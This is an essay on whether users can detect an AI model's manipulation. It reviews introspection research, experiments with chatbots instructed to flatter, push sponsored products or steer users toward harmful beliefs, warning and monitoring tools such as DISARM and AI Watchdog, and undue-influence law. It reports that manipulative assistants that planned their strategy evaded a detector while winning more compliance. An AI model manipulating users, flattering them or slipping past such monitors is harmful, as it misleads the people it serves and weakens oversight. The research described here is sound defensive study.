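Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgments. When asked to explain a judgment, people consider what would plausibly cause it and report that, though this may feel to them like introspection. Their explanations are therefore correct only when the real cause is a plausible one.

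In one demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

In another study, people watched an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the features irritating. Flattery could mislead people in the same way. A user might trust an assistant's advice because the assistant praised her, but say she likes the assistant because its advice is good.

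Nisbett and Bellows ran a stricter test. They had women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, and varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant and said how each fact had affected their judgments. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed how such facts would affect them. The table shows how closely these answers matched, where 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship and a negative number means a tendency to get things backwards.

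| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and the facts' real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers explained their judgments of intelligence well, but outsiders did just as well, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other judgments, both groups were about equally inaccurate. Each correlation rests on only five facts, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is what one would expect if both groups relied on the same common beliefs.

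Common beliefs about AI may therefore shape what people report about its influence. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a writing tool might say that it only helped with the wording. Beliefs about what influences us can also lead people to report influence that didn't happen. In another of the 1977 studies, people watched a film while a power saw made a noise in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. If more people come to believe that chatbots manipulate users, reports of manipulation could rise without anyone getting better at noticing it.

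People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own views. Some moved towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these participants gave their new opinion as their old one. The people who wrote about social media with a biased assistant made a similar mistake about their earlier views.

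### Defending a choice one didn't make

These experiments compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do this with a card trick:

1. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one.
2. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. In three of the 15 rounds, a hidden duplicate allowed him to hand over the face the participant had rejected.
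3. The participant picked up the photograph and explained the choice.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and saw two quite different faces noticed no more than 27%. Later interviews raised the overall figure to 26% at most.

People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as its dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so they had kept some trace of it. The researchers called the failure to notice "choice blindness". They also described the experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

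*Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the swapped-photograph method to investments and pensions, which matter more than a preference between two strangers' faces. According to the paper, many people miss such changes even when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account. Swapping someone's choice isn't an attempt to persuade them, so the result is most relevant to assistants that act for people. If Nadia picked one lender and the assistant applied to another, she might approve the form and give sensible reasons for a choice she never made.

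### Bias as something other people have

The participants' confidence that they would have spotted the swap resembles a general tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross named this tendency in *The bias blind spot* (2002). In their surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In another study, participants thought a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result was biased, but saw no bias in their own equally self-serving explanations.

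Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons why people miss influence on themselves, apart from the wish to think well of oneself. One is that people rely heavily on introspection to decide whether they are biased, although bias tends to work outside awareness. If Nadia searches her mind for signs that the assistant steered her and finds none, she may conclude that it didn't. If her brother took an assistant's advice, she would have to judge whether it had steered him by what he did, because she can't search his mind.

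The other reason is that people assume they see the world as it is and conclude that anyone who sees it differently is biased. This fits the finding that people noticed a writing assistant's slant mostly when it disagreed with them, and saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

### What normally puts people on guard

People do have some defence against persuasion, however. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposes that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they would then use this knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. A shopper who knows that "only two left" is a sales tactic can ignore it or decide she wants the coat anyway.

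All of this depends on recognising the attempt to influence. Friestad and Wright were writing about marketing, where several cues usually reveal the attempt, but Nadia's conversation with her assistant has none of them.

| Cue | In a bank | In Nadia's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A visible seller | A clerk wears the bank's logo | The lender never appears, and its app comes up in advice from the assistant that writes her emails |
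| A separate advertisement | A poster for loans hangs on the wall | The recommendation is part of the reply she asked for |
| A known motive | Customers know that the bank profits from lending | She doesn't know that the lender pays for mentions |
| Another source to compare | Another bank across the road has its own rates | She sees one answer, and it looks complete |

The e-book experiment gives this explanation some support, because people were better at identifying the sponsored books when a warning and labels revealed the chatbot's motive.

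Even people who know a tactic may not think of it in time. According to a summary in *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people infer a motive to persuade depends on how easily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Someone writing a difficult message to her brother has little capacity to spare, and she is unlikely to suspect that the assistant that helped with her tax return yesterday is trying to persuade her.

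The model is less helpful with sycophancy, where there may be no seller to recognise. Flattery can also work on people who know it is empty. In an experiment that Fogg and Nass (1997) describe in *Silicon sycophants*, 41 people worked on a task with a computer and got either generic feedback, praise they thought was sincere, or praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance. Compared with the people who got generic feedback, those who got the empty praise felt better, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere.

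The groups were too small to show how strong the effect was. A good mood might also explain all of the ratings, even if no one believed the praise. Either way, the praise worked on people who knew it was empty.

### Did researchers ask the right questions?

Some psychologists think this literature makes people look more ignorant of their own minds than they are. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviews several prominent lines of research and finds little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. It argues that many researchers measured awareness badly.

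Newell and Shanks use the stockings as one of their examples. People usually look at a row of items from left to right. A shopper who switches to each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before ends up with the right-most pair, and can truthfully say that she chose by quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that decision.

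Nadia's explanation could be true in the same way. Suppose the assistant reminded her of the unpaid first loan and she refused because of it. She knows why she refused, but she leaves out that the assistant chose to mention the unpaid loan rather than, say, the time her brother paid her rent. So even if Newell and Shanks are right that decisions rest mainly on conscious reasons, people can still miss manipulation, because the manipulation may lie in how they came to have those reasons.

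Newell and Shanks also cite later research in which people explained their own responses better than observers could. In one study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts, each showing how strongly one doctor had weighed factors such as age and cholesterol, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People may therefore know more about their own judgments than they can put into words when a researcher asks.

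Participants may also notice something and not mention it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence doesn't hold up once one considers how participants respond to what they think researchers expect. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that his participants had not simply been afraid to say that something odd was going on, and that the interviews confirmed this.

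Other psychologists think Newell and Shanks's critique goes too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that many measures of awareness are weak, but say the critique understates the evidence for unconscious influence. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) worry that readers will wrongly conclude that no such influences exist.

### A better test

Newell and Shanks set out four criteria for a good measure of awareness, and an experiment with a chatbot could meet them.

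| Criterion | Meaning | In a chatbot experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The answer doesn't depend on irrelevant things, such as a wish to please the researcher | Pay people for correct answers, and give some of them a neutral chatbot |
| Relevant | The question concerns the information people actually used | Ask for the main reason behind the choice and where it came from |
| Immediate | The question comes during the decision or straight after it | Ask as soon as people choose, before explaining the study |
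| Sensitive | People have the same cues as when they decided | Show them the conversation again and have them mark any push |

Several of the chatbot experiments don't meet these criteria. The study of harmful advice, for instance, asked only about overall impressions, and such a general question can miss a lot. In the face experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked increasingly specific questions. They report that if they had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one additional detection.

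Specific questions can create the suspicion they are meant to measure. Johansson and colleagues found that people became more watchful after noticing one swap, and believe that most would have caught the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them. An experimenter could therefore question some participants during the conversation and others only at the end, to compare what people can notice when they are looking for influence with what they notice in ordinary use.

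Nisbett and Wilson would count people as aware of an influence only if they describe it more accurately than outsiders who know the situation only in general terms. In a chatbot experiment, the outsiders could read a short description of the assistant and guess what it had favoured. If the outsiders guessed as well as the users, the users' correct answers might reflect only a general belief about what chatbots do.

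### Do experts and experienced users notice more?

Experts can tell when a suggestion is wrong, but Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that this is a different skill from noticing that their view of the problem has changed. A scientist can reject every comment an assistant makes on a grant proposal and still come away worrying about the issues it raised.

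Requarth supports this with research on other kinds of influence. In one study, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued properties after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and pointed to the property's features and their own judgment. Expertise seems to have given the agents better explanations without making them harder to influence. The study is only indirect evidence about chatbots, which, unlike an asking price, can argue and adapt to the person reading.

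Knowing how AI works doesn't clearly help either. Requarth describes a 2025 study in which people used ChatGPT to solve questions from the American law school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. The study didn't test whether people could notice being influenced, but it suggests that users shouldn't take feeling well informed about AI as evidence that they would.

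Knowing about the topic might offer some protection. In the 2026 comparison of chatbots with expert persuaders, the AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But those people may have been harder to impress with new facts, without being any more aware of the persuasion.

The evidence on heavy use is even thinner. People who often use AI for writing were very good at recognising AI-written articles, but that skill doesn't help Nadia, who already knows who wrote her draft. In the memory experiment, most participants used AI regularly and still often took credit for its ideas, but the reported results don't show whether light users did worse. Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to look for unnoticed changes in their thinking.

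There is also reason to doubt that practice alone would help. Shoppers learn about sales tactics partly by finding out afterwards that someone misled them, as when the "last two" coats are still on the rack a week later, but an assistant's users may never find out. Unless somebody tells Nadia that the lender paid for the mention, she could have a hundred more conversations like it without learning to recognize paid advice.

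## Do warnings, labels and detection tools help?

Nadia can't give less weight to a paid recommendation unless she knows it was paid for. A company could disclose the payment, or software could flag it, in more or less detail.

| What the user learns | What Nadia might see |
|---|---|
| AI is involved | "You are talking to an AI" |
| The assistant has an aim or a bias | "This assistant earns a commission from a lending app" |
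| A particular sentence uses a particular tactic for a particular end | A highlight on "only a weak person gives in twice", with a note that this shames her into refusing so that her brother will need the app |

### Labelling AI

Labelling a text as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

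Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 2 points either way. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another experiment, people thought an AI source was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Both results are compatible with the later finding if people rate AI writing lower but are still persuaded by it.

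People talking to a chatbot may also know it is an AI without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Some saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. Their opinions moved by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for those who saw no label. But at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label they had never seen.

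Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, however. When Gallegos and colleagues didn't tell readers who wrote the message, only 31% thought it was AI. The label was therefore news to many people, yet it made no difference. Perhaps people find a factual argument convincing regardless of who wrote it.

### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions: which position to argue for, to persuade people with facts, and to hide that it was doing so. This group's opinions moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as the other groups'. Participants also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no label, so they didn't simply leave early.

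It is hard to say whether halving the effect is too little or too much. The chatbot argued with facts, so the disclosure may have prevented some learning. An ideal warning would remove only the influence that people would object to on reflection, and the experiment didn't measure that influence separately.

Disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties against it. This gives campaigns a reason to hide their aims or misrepresent them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

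Warnings about flattery have been less successful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot had been instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and some of them also saw a warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

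The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, and may give a false sense of protection.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that the explicit warnings may have helped people's judgment slightly but are unlikely to have helped much. The warnings lowered how objective people thought the chatbot was by 0.11 standard deviations, and lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, although only the first was statistically significant.

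Warnings also failed to protect people who wrote with a biased assistant, and the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment had no clear effect on what people chose. The campaign disclosure may have worked better because people knew which position the chatbot would push, whereas people who saw the banner about flattery had to decide for themselves whether the chatbot was flattering them at that moment. Flattery may also be harder to discount than a campaign's arguments, because it supports what people already want to believe about themselves. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether either explanation is right.

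### Flagging tactics as they happen

Smith and colleagues tested much more specific warnings with DISARM, a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics and hidden aims during the conversation. It works in four steps:

1. Before each reply, the chatbot makes a private plan. It chooses at most one of 17 tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and at most one of five hidden aims, such as selling something or making the user dependent on it.
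2. DISARM uses the plan to put a small tag under the reply, naming the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
3. If the user opens the reply, the manipulative phrase appears highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it may work on the reader and the aim it may serve.
4. A summary counts the tactics and aims in the whole conversation and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

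After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupts the user to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial follows. After that, users can ignore everything except the tags. In the pilot, people found a permanent panel of details overwhelming and rarely used it.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they picked from a short list. The chatbot steered them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages and rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Agreement rose by 15.3 points among people with an ordinary chat window and by 3.3 points, or 78% less, among those with DISARM.

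DISARM also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. They rated its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and saw its advice as more biased (5.6 compared with 4.3). Ratings of its ethics fell more than ratings of its ability. People's willingness to follow its advice also fell, but less than their trust in its intentions.

The 78% figure needs some caution because Smith and colleagues chose topics on which an earlier experiment had found large shifts in belief. The comparison group also saw no alerts of any kind, so the single notice that the chatbot could be manipulative might account for much of the effect. That notice may also have led some participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find and report less change. A comparison with vague or randomly placed tags would help show whether the details mattered.

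The researchers then sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM users into 16 kinds of response, in five groups. The shares add up to more than 100% because some messages belong to more than one group.

| Group | Share of messages | Kinds of response |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | Continuing as normal; giving a short, passive reply |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | Questioning the logic; saying the advice doesn't fit one's situation or values; giving a counter-example; asking for evidence |
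| Redirecting the chatbot | 24.0% | Asking for specifics; refusing a suggestion; asking for other perspectives; telling it to drop a style of argument |
| Reacting emotionally | 7.0% | Expressing disbelief; expressing discomfort; being hostile |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | Pointing out a pattern of steering; asking whether it is manipulating; ordering it to stop |

People disputed the chatbot's claims roughly six times as often as they questioned why it was making them. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but this doesn't show that resisting protects people, since those who are hard to persuade probably argue more anyway. The table also can't show whether the alerts made people resist, because it includes messages from before the first alert and the researchers didn't sort the other group's messages for comparison.

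### Alerts for an unknown assistant

DISARM's alerts were based on the chatbot's plan, which nobody outside the company would normally see. A tool for an assistant like Nadia's would have to infer the tactics and aims from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model agreed with them little better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% reduction therefore shows what alerts might achieve with access to the plan, but it is little evidence of how well a tool would work without it.

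A second tool uses only the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate language model detects one of five manipulative patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user didn't raise, or giving harmful advice.

They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to use one of the patterns in ten of its 28 replies, and participants made a choice after each of those ten. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative. The table shows how often they chose what the chatbot steered them toward and how many of the ten manipulative replies they flagged.

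| Protection (30 people each) | Followed the steer | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the steer. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The researchers had expected the written reply to make people think harder, but it had no detectable benefit. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate benefits from the other protections.

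None of the protections clearly helped people recognise manipulation. Eighty percent of participants flagged nothing, and people who got the dismissible warning reported no more manipulation afterwards than the unprotected group. People who were better at spotting fake news flagged more replies, but went along with the steering about as often as everyone else. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

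Clicking the flag was optional, though, and someone who had just watched a dog bark at a message had little reason to flag it as well. The warnings may also have lowered compliance by making people more reluctant to accept any suggestion, rather than by helping them resist manipulation, since many of the choices were about whether to accept a suggestion. A comparison with non-manipulative suggestions would help to separate these explanations.

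The detector's results matched the researchers' script on about 80% of replies. It did better than the model Smith and colleagues tried, probably because the patterns were easier to spot. The chatbot's instructions described them explicitly, and two people who checked a sample agreed closely on which replies contained them. The patterns in real manipulation may be less clear.

### Manipulative wording and actual influence

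Even a detector that identified every tactic might not show who had been influenced. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PUPPET, a collection of 1,035 conversations in which people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o everyday questions such as "Should I start investing?" The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a beneficial one in others, and none in the rest. The study had six versions, and in three of them the chatbot also tailored its replies to a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky.

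The researchers then scored every conversation using nine measures from existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasion. Eight were almost uncorrelated with how much people's beliefs had changed (correlations between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

A message's influence depends on the reader as well as the wording. Suppose an assistant tells Nadia that a loving sister would never refuse. A detector would probably flag this, correctly, as a guilt trip, but Nadia has heard it from her mother for years and ignores it. The assistant then remarks that many families find it easier to involve a lender. The detector would miss this remark because it sounds harmless, yet it changes Nadia's mind. The Google DeepMind study likewise found that using more manipulative tactics didn't consistently make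 a chatbot more influential.

Shen and colleagues also had four language models predict people's final ratings from the conversation, the belief and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than for the detectors. Adding information about users' personality and background didn't consistently improve the predictions.

These predictions are still of little use for warning an individual. They were typically off by 20 to 22 points, on a measure that gives large errors extra weight. Guessing the average change for everybody would have been nearly as accurate, because the actual changes varied by about 22 points. Part of the correlation may also come from the initial ratings, since a person who starts at 95 can't move up much.

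Detection tools may be worse at catching more effective manipulation. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had AI assistants steer simulated users towards bad decisions. Assistants that planned their strategy first got more compliance from users but lower manipulation scores from the detector. This evidence is only suggestive, because the users were also language models and the paper came out of a short research competition.

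### What protection costs

A warning tool has to balance missed manipulation against false alarms. The detector that Pi and colleagues tested almost never flagged a harmless assistant, but it missed 73% of the manipulative ones. When they had it give a score from 0 to 10 and counted even low scores as suspicious, it missed only 20%. A lower threshold usually means more false alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use, where manipulation is presumably rarer than in an experiment. Among people who got AI Watchdog's dismissible warnings, the detector caught about 87% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged about 23% of the others, with the script determining which replies counted as manipulative. Roughly two-thirds of its alerts were correct. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative, the same detector would raise about 26 false alarms for every correct alert, and users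 would soon start ignoring it.

Even accurate warnings may become less effective over time. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated security warnings, which is one reason DISARM interrupts users only once. But their test of DISARM lasted a single session, as did the other experiments on warnings described here.

Warnings could also make people distrust good advice. After the researchers in the DISARM experiment told everyone about the manipulation, trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. Some distrust is reasonable after such an experience, but a person who rejects all AI advice loses the benefits of good advice.

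Smith and colleagues also worry that an interface that flags manipulation may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when they would do better to leave. The experiment couldn't show whether the alerts would make people leave, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

Finally, a tool like AI Watchdog requires users to trust a second AI to judge the first. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor also persuades users. Theirs changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation, and a company could use the same method to steer customers away from a rival's advice. The monitor also has to read every message, and could identify which users are easiest to influence. The researchers therefore want independent audits of the monitor, and they want it to run on the user's own device, which their prototype did not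 yet do.

### Removing the hidden aim

Companies could instead keep sales pitches out of the advice. In the e-book experiment, people chose sponsored books less than half as often when the chatbot wasn't instructed to argue for them. Removing the sales pitch therefore reduced those choices far more than disclosing it did, and it didn't require users to notice anything.

Users can't check whether a company has done this. An auditor with access to an assistant's instructions could look for a sponsor's aims, but might miss a bias that the assistant picked up in training. Shen and colleagues propose auditing the assistant's effect on beliefs. Auditors could have volunteers talk to the assistant and compare their opinions before and after with those of a control group. An average shift towards a sponsor's product would show up across hundreds of people, even if nobody could predict how a particular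 person would react. The auditors would still have to judge whether good arguments had caused the shift.

Reading an assistant's plans would also make warnings more accurate, but a company that can do this has better options than labelling the replies. Smith and colleagues suggest using the plan to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it. They also think an assistant should drop its hidden aim when a user objects, or hand the conversation to another assistant without that aim.

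Separating advice from sales would not protect Nadia from an assistant that flatters her because of how its developers trained it. In that case, there is no sponsor to remove. Ibrahim and colleagues think developers should change the assistant's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions before it takes a side.

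## When is an assistant's influence undue, and who answers for it?

Suppose Nadia asks an assistant for running shoes that suit her bad knees. It recommends a pair whose maker pays for mentions, and a month later she loves them. She can't point to any loss, so it isn't obvious that anyone wronged her. Philosophers have proposed several ways to judge whether such a choice was really hers, and courts and legislators have made rules about when influence goes too far.

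### Was the choice hers?

One test is whether Nadia would endorse her choice after learning how it came about. The philosopher John Christman defends a version in which a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. Nadia might hear about the payment and say she doesn't mind, because the shoes are good. But she would be endorsing the shoes more than the way the assistant picked them. If they had hurt her knees, she would probably have condemned the same advice. Most people who kept their e-book also stood by that decision after learning about the sponsorship, and their answers are equally hard to interpret.

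Another test is whether the influence respected her reasoning. If the assistant told her truthfully that the shoes have a well-cushioned heel, it gave her a relevant reason. If it left out a cheaper pair with the same heel because that maker doesn't pay, it failed the test, even if she finds the shoes comfortable.

A third test is whether the influencer is willing to disclose the method. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a version from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that governments should avoid policies they would be unwilling to defend in public. A company that would rather not tell Nadia about the payment presumably expects her to discount the advice if she knows. But a company that has read the research on "Sponsored" labels might willingly disclose the payment and keep disparaging the other shoes.

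| How the assistant sells the shoes | Would she endorse it? | Does it respect her reasoning? | Would the company disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It compares every pair fairly but hides the payment | Probably | Mostly | No |
| It reveals the payment, then says that only quitters buy cheap shoes | Perhaps, since she likes them | No | Yes |
| It hides the payment and an equally good pair at half the price | Probably not | No | No |

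Nadia's endorsement depends partly on luck, and it comes too late to guide whoever designs the assistant. The company's willingness to disclose is easy to check in advance, but that test would miss pressure that the assistant applies openly. Respect for her reasoning seems the best of the three standards but is the hardest for her to apply, because she would need to know what the assistant left out and why.

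### Undue influence in contracts and wills

Courts ask more narrowly whether someone obtained a person's consent improperly. In English law, a court can set aside a contract or gift that one person obtained through undue influence over another. The leading modern case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts.

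A person can prove the pressure directly, but it usually happens in private. The court can therefore presume undue influence if she shows two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other person. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the court takes this for granted.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation. Giving an adviser a house does, while giving him a birthday present doesn't.

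The other side must then show that she decided freely, often with evidence that an independent adviser had explained the transaction to her. Such advice isn't always enough, because a person can understand what she is signing and still be under someone's influence.

Influence can be undue even if the influencer meant no harm. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave large sums to its superior, who spent the money on the order's charitable work. The judges didn't accuse the superior of selfishness. The woman lost mainly because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

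Wills are harder to challenge in England, where courts don't presume undue influence and a challenger has to prove coercion. Many American states do allow a presumption, typically when someone the dead person trusted helped arrange the will and benefits from it. Suppose a companion chatbot persuades a lonely man to leave his savings to the company that runs it. His children might be able to rely on the presumption in one of those states, but in England they would have to prove that the chatbot had overpowered his wishes.

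### How well does an assistant fit the doctrine?

People confide in assistants and rely on their advice, so the element of trust may be easy to show. Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI isn't sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. This difference may matter less than it appears to, since the superior in *Allcard* had no bad intention either, and a court could look to the company that set the assistant's purposes.

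The transaction is a bigger problem, because running shoes at a normal price need no explanation and would give a court no reason to presume undue influence. A loan at ruinous interest might give it a reason. But Nadia's assistant influences her, while the lender makes the contract with her brother. Under *Etridge*, a lender can lose its rights if it should have suspected that someone else was abusing the borrower's trust and took no reasonable steps to protect the borrower. A lender that pays for mentions knows that the assistant has an interest in recommending it, but a court might not treat that as a warning of abuse.

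Some legal scholars would instead hold the company responsible under fiduciary law, which requires people such as trustees and lawyers to be loyal to those they serve. Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that an assistant can create such a duty through how it presents itself and the trust it cultivates, and that the duty falls on the company that deployed it. Whether the duty arises would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, what the system tells users about itself, and how users rely on it. The company couldn't take kickbacks or use its terms of service to avoid the duty. Marks thinks courts can impose this duty without new legislation.

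An August 2025 UK Supreme Court judgment on car loans suggests how such a claim might fare. The court held that car dealers who took commissions from lenders without properly telling buyers owed those buyers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were obviously selling for their own profit. One buyer still won under consumer credit law. The commission made up 55% of what he paid for credit, and the dealer had concealed its ties to the lender. A company that advertises an assistant as being on the user's side would find it harder to argue that it was obviously selling something. But a judge could also decide that a company offering a general-purpose chatbot had not promised its users loyalty.

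Keren (2023), in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, wants courts to extend the doctrine of undue influence beyond its traditional limits to cover all kinds of digital manipulation. That would help people like Nadia's brother, but it might also let buyers escape ordinary contracts whenever a seller had exploited a common bias. The question matters especially in the United Kingdom, where the European Union's ban on manipulative AI does not apply (*AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, 2026).

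### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, but only when all of the article's elements are present. The table applies these elements to the lending app, following the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

| Element | What it requires | The lending app |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Possibly deceptive, if paid advice poses as neutral |
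| Impaired decision | The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to decide in an informed way | Doubtful, if Nadia only lacked one fact |
| Different decision | The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided | Likely, if she would never have mentioned the app |
| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to | Possible, if her brother takes on a debt he can't repay |

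In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

DLA Piper (2025) notes in a summary of the guidelines that the Commission doesn't require human intent to deceive, despite the word "purposefully". The ban could therefore cover a tactic that an assistant learned in training, unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either. The Act's introductory recitals include people who know about a technique but can't resist it, so the ban can cover open pressure that some philosophers would not call manipulation.

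Much influence remains lawful. The Commission accepts emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate, and it doesn't regard personalised advertising as inherently manipulative. One example of a permitted use in Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* is a companion system that tries to be engaging without manipulation or deception.

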